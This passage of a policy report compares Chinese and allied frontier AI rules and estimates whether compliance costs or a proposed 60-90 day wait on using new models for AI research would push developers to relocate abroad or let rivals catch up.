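| Main dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Political content, discrimination, breaches of other people's rights |
| Before launch | Report to the AI Office; no approval needed | Security assessment and registration |
| Weights for users abroad | Covered if people in the EU can download them | Not covered |

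China's procedure is stricter than the EU's but mostly covers different risks, so a model could pass every question about politics and discrimination and still help someone make a pathogen. The rules also apply only to services offered inside China, so a developer can satisfy its regulator by filtering its hosted chatbot and publish the model's weights abroad without those filters.

Chinese officials' concerns about AI have moved closer to the allies'. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee under the internet regulator updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control and help with biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. If Beijing turned it into a mandatory review of frontier models, as Cheung and Wang think it might, Chinese developers would have to run some of the same tests as OpenAI, even without European pressure.

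In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, have people try to make their models misbehave, and be more open about the results. The commitments resemble those Western companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, but do not set a level of danger at which a company must stop.

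Zhipu, the Beijing developer now known as Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments, which included publishing a safety framework. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares companies' frameworks with the EU Code, lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Attitudes toward regulation probably don't fully explain the gap, since Meta and xAI have frameworks despite having little enthusiasm for regulation. American developers face questions about their frameworks from customers and journalists, and now requirements under state law, while Z.ai faces few of these pressures at home.

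### When customers import the weights

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) reports that startups and large companies are adopting the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The chairs' examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said a year earlier that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

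When customers import a model's weights, a ban threatens them more than the developer. If 1,000 American companies ran Qwen on servers rented from American cloud providers, a ban would cost Alibaba little, but the companies would all have to rebuild their software.

Alibaba does benefit from this popularity, including through outside improvements to its models and a wider audience for its cloud business. It also sells some of its largest models, such as Qwen3-Max, only as a hosted service. If Chinese developers offered more of their best models only this way, they would earn more abroad and have more to lose there.

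For now the allies have to work through companies in their own countries that offer foreign models. When Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to its Azure cloud service in January 2025, it said it had put the model through safety evaluations first. Cloud providers have the staff to do this routinely. But EU law rarely makes anyone other than the original developer responsible for a general-purpose model. A company that modifies one takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses a great deal of computing power, and TechInformed quotes officials who expected "very, very few cases" of this.

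The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) thinks Europe mostly doesn't need a new law, because the EU AI Act already applies to foreign developers. But it also estimates that open models match a new frontier capability after about six months, which leaves regulators little time to use the Act.

The House chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them. This would reduce the security risk that worries them, but it would exclude Chinese models however well their developers had tested them. If contractors could instead use any model that had passed agreed tests, Alibaba would have a reason to submit Qwen, because some of its paying customers also want government work. The chairs would probably reject such a rule, since a test for weapons abilities cannot rule out a hidden backdoor. They warn that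 removing the models later would take years, so either rule would be easier to introduce soon.

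## Whether frontier development can move to another jurisdiction

Allied rules would cover the United States, where companies train most frontier models, so a developer looking for looser rules would have to move somewhere such as the Gulf. Economists have spent decades testing whether factories move to places with looser rules.

### Polluting industries

A pollution haven is a country that attracts polluting industries because its environmental rules are weak. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, reviewed studies of how firms responded to environmental rules. They found that strict rules shifted some trade, jobs and plants elsewhere in the short run, mainly in a group of heavily polluting or energy-intensive industries, but that these effects were small compared with general trends in production.

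The cleaner technology that Abiri cites in favour of regulation did not benefit firms enough to cover their costs. Companies mostly paid those costs and stayed where they were.

Europe's carbon market is a useful test because it covered heavy industry in some countries and not in others. The OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* reports that the system cut emissions by 10% between 2005 and 2012 and had either no significant effect or a positive one on firms' economic results. However, many factories received most of their permits free in those years and permit prices were often low, so these results don't show what firms would do under a heavy burden.

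Factories seem to move more when they can keep their customers. The economist Michael Greenstone estimated that American counties under stricter Clean Air Act rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries between 1972 and 1987, relative to counties with looser rules. Some of those jobs moved to the looser counties, and the comparison counts those jobs twice. Still, a factory that moved to the next county could sell to the same buyers. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it could train abroad and still sell to the bloc with no conditions.

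### Bitcoin miners after China's ban

Bitcoin mining moved much faster than any factory. Miners run specialised computers that compete to add the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public record, and the winner earns new coins. The Chinese authorities shut down mining in May and June 2021. The table gives the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's estimates of the two countries' shares of the world's mining power.

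| Month | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% |
| August 2021 | Almost none | 35.4% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 27.7% |
| January 2022 | 21.11% | 37.84% |

China's share was already falling before the ban. Total mining power then dropped by about half within two months and took most of the rest of the year to recover, so many machines did stop.

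Miners could leave this quickly because they needed only their machines, cheap electricity and an internet connection. They had no customers to lose, since a coin mined in Texas is worth the same as one mined in Sichuan. They also had no reason to stay, because the ban left them no way to keep mining legally.

But some of the miners who seemed to leave China had stayed. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) attributes China's return to covert operations. Nobody could have installed a fifth of the world's mining power there between August and September, and South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports that miners probably used overseas proxies to hide their location until they felt safe. They also spread their machines across small sites and used off-grid electricity. Four years after the ban, Bitcoin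 News put China's share of mining power at 14.06%, using data from the mining company Luxor.

Frontier training would be harder to hide than cryptocurrency mining because it needs thousands of closely linked chips, whereas each mining machine can work alone.

### What a developer would have to move

Most frontier developers rent the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The research group estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Meta train frontier models on their own chips, but to move abroad, a company like Anthropic would have to persuade its cloud providers to move too or find new ones.

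Most of the chips are also in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, leaving about 18% for everywhere else, including allies such as Japan and most of Europe. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

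A developer that moved to China would find far less computing capacity. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The Gulf is a more plausible destination because developers want electricity quickly. *The Compute Coalition*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. It would therefore be worth paying at least double the American price for power to start a year sooner. The report ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the two most competitive places to build.

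Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the Emirates and 3.5 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia, but these may not all be built. After war broke out in Iran, Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

These projects also need American export licences for their chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42 and as many for Humain, a Saudi company. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server's power, 35,000 chips use about 70 megawatts, a little over 1% of the Emirati plan. Later approvals may have added more, but the US government can stop approving exports at any stage. A developer that moved to Abu Dhabi to escape American rules would still need US approval to get more of these chips.

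Companies can also build data centres in the Gulf while remaining based in the bloc. If an American developer trains a model in Abu Dhabi, American law can still regulate the company, but a rule that applied only to operators of data centres inside the bloc would not cover the site.

Research staff are a large part of the cost of developing a frontier model, and they could move more easily than a power station. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that staff make up 29–49% of the cost, hardware 47–67% and energy only 2–6%. Cheap power is therefore a weak reason for an AI developer to move abroad, unlike for an aluminium smelter. The large developers already have research offices in several countries, so they would probably hire more people abroad before asking everyone in San Francisco to move.

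Their finances also tie them to the United States. Anthropic raised $81 billion on Nasdaq in November, in the largest share offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It expects to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure with six partners over a decade (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). About 80% of that is either non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Anthropic could in principle use some of this capacity from a new headquarters abroad, but if it trained elsewhere, it would have to pay for the new capacity as well.

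If Anthropic moved to another jurisdiction, most of its customers would still be in the allied bloc. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), and some of that must have come from Europe and other likely members of the bloc. About 47% of its sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, which would also have to obey the allies' rules.

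Anthropic could move its legal home more cheaply than its development work. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Delaware corporation with a head office in San Francisco, whose co-founders would control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. But reincorporating in Dubai would achieve little, since neither the EU AI Act nor California's law depends on where a company is based. Facebook's change of contract worked because the users it affected were outside Europe, whereas an AI developer's American customers would still be in America.

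### What the rules cost

Published estimates of compliance costs mostly cover ordinary AI systems or paperwork. The EU Code gives no figure, only a reference to a "significant investment of time and resources", according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. The same article cites a 2024 estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office that a high-risk system costs about $600,000 to bring into compliance and $100,000 a year afterwards. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000, or 17% of development costs, for some systems.

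A developer that uses ten times as many chips does not have to write ten times as many documents, so applying the 17% to a frontier model, which would mean $170 million on a $1 billion training run, would overstate the cost.

AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, estimated that complying with New York's RAISE Act, a law aimed at frontier developers, would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year. The estimate is rough because it came from asking AI models to read the Act before legislators amended it. At $200 an hour, the top figure comes to about $560,000. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, or about $560,000 every seven minutes.

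Official estimates of compliance costs can be much too low. AEI used two AI models to estimate the hours needed to comply with California's rule on privacy risk assessments and got 400 to 580, compared with the official estimate of 120. But even if complying with the RAISE Act cost a hundred times the top estimate, the $56 million would be less than 1% of the $7.33 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in 2025.

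The cost would be a larger share of revenue for smaller developers. For the Seoul company in the earlier example, which has revenue of $200 million a year, $56 million would be 28% of revenue. AI may lower these costs for everyone. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will run evaluations, write transparency reports and monitor for incidents, which is much of what current laws require.

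None of these estimates includes the cost of delaying a model, which for a large developer could be far greater than the cost of all the paperwork.

### A developer decides whether to leave

Suppose a developer in California expects revenue of $40 billion next year, twice this year's. It makes 85% of its sales in the bloc and keeps 30 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers. It spends $200 million a year complying with the allies' testing and reporting rules, and it trains on one gigawatt of computing power. These numbers are invented, and the compliance budget is deliberately high.

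If the developer moves abroad but keeps selling in the bloc, it still has to follow the rules on selling. Suppose these account for $150 million of the annual budget, so moving saves the other $50 million. Moving also interrupts the developer's access to computing power. If this delays a gigawatt of capacity by a year, and the loss per megawatt is the same as in the Carnegie estimate, the delay costs $5 billion. The developer would need 100 years of savings to recover that.

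The developer could also stop selling in the bloc and save the full $200 million, but it would lose 85% of its $12 billion profit, or $10.2 billion a year.

Moving would be a bad choice even if the developer's compliance budget were ten times as large. The developer would then save $500 million a year, but it would need ten years to recover the cost of the move, and its chips would be long out of date by then.

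### A 60 to 90 day wait

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a rule requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) explains that the aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better versions of themselves. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen.

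The delay to the next model should be shorter than the wait, because researchers can keep using the older model in the meantime. If research is 1.5 times as fast with the new model, researchers get as much done in 90 days with the old model as in 60 days with the new one, so a 90-day wait delays the next model by 30 days. In general, the delay is the wait multiplied by (1 − 1/s), where research is s times as fast with the new model as with the old one.

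| Speed with the new model compared with the old | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The rule therefore hardly burdens a developer while new models help only a little with research, but burdens it heavily once they do most of the research themselves, which is the situation Amodei wants to slow down. The developer also has more reason to escape the rule as models do more of the research.

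Suppose the California developer faces a 90-day wait and its new models speed research up 1.5 times. After two models, it is 60 days behind where it would have been. If its revenue depends on how good its models are and would otherwise double every year, the delay costs it about 11% of the year's revenue, or $4.3 billion in sales and $1.3 billion in profit.

| | Testing and reporting only | With a 90-day wait |
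|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving from moving but still selling to the bloc | $0.05 billion | $1.3 billion |
| One-off cost of moving | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Time to recover that cost | 100 years | Under 4 years |
| Yearly saving from moving and giving up the bloc | $0.2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Yearly profit lost by giving up the bloc | $10.2 billion | $10.2 billion |

Moving now looks worthwhile if the developer can keep its customers. The wait concerns what a company does inside its own laboratory, which is the conduct it can most easily move out of the bloc's reach. The gap also widens with each new model, so the developer would recover its costs sooner than the table suggests.

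The calculation probably overstates the incentive to move abroad. The developer's rivals inside the bloc would have to wait too, so customers who wanted something better could get it only from developers outside it. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. But that help came from several generations of models, so one new model probably speeds up development by less than the 1.5 times assumed here.

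The allies could also remove most of the benefit of moving by requiring proof of the wait before a developer could sell the resulting model in the bloc, wherever it did its research. To avoid the rule, a developer would have to give up $10.2 billion a year in profit to save $1.5 billion. The rule would also cover Chinese developers with customers in the bloc, but not those that only publish weights.

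Regulators would struggle to check compliance with such a rule abroad. Amodei's proposals for the United States include evaluators inside each company, but the allies could not put evaluators in an Abu Dhabi laboratory without the Emirati government's consent. Even with access, evaluators would have to distinguish research use of AI from other uses. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes this point about its proposed limit on risk, which would require auditors to identify the interactions in which AI is automating AI research.

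Besides refusing licences for new chips, the American government could stop a developer from moving to escape the wait by treating the transfer of model weights to the new site as an export. It would want to keep its AI developers, unlike the government that Bitcoin miners faced, which wanted them gone.

Anthropic has accepted some delay without a law requiring it. The Straits Times reports that it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. It did this even though its shares had just started trading, which gave it a strong reason to avoid looking slow. But it can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, and it chose a wait of 14 days when its own chief executive recommends at least 60. At a speed-up of 1.5 times, the shorter wait loses it about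 5 days per model instead of 20 to 30. Competition seems to limit how much delay even a willing company will accept.

### Leaving or losing ground

Frontier development can also shift to another country without any developer moving, if a developer in Hangzhou catches up while one in San Francisco obeys the rules. Amodei stresses this danger in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks agreement with China on safety.

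The evidence suggests that safety rules are more likely to help Chinese rivals gain ground than to make developers relocate. Those rivals do not need to move chips, persuade staff or break contracts, and their models are only months behind. But testing and reporting rules alone would help them very little, since such rules barely delay regulated developers' next models.

A waiting period for each new model would give a rival more time to catch up. Suppose allied developers are eight months ahead and the rival is not slowed at all. If the lead shrinks by 30 days with each new model, it lasts for about eight models. If the new models make research five times as fast, the lead shrinks by 72 days each time and is gone by the fourth model.

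If American developers slowed down, their Chinese rivals would probably slow down as well. AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies would have less to copy through distillation or to steal. If each American delay held them back by half as much, the American lead would last twice as long as it would if only American developers slowed down.

China's shortage of computing power would also limit how fast its developers could take advantage of a wait. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Smuggling makes up some of the difference. By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. China's six leading AI firms also earn about 10% as much from AI as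 OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they have less to spend on catching up.

New companies are the most likely to choose another country because of the rules. A group of researchers who leave an American laboratory have no customers, leases or listed shares to keep them in the country, and a Gulf investment fund could offer them money, electricity and a quick permit. They would still need licensed chips, and many more than a start-up normally gets. Some projects would never start, like the apps that developers never released after the GDPR took effect. Because nobody can count companies that were never founded, the allies would have trouble telling whether their rules had driven new developers away.
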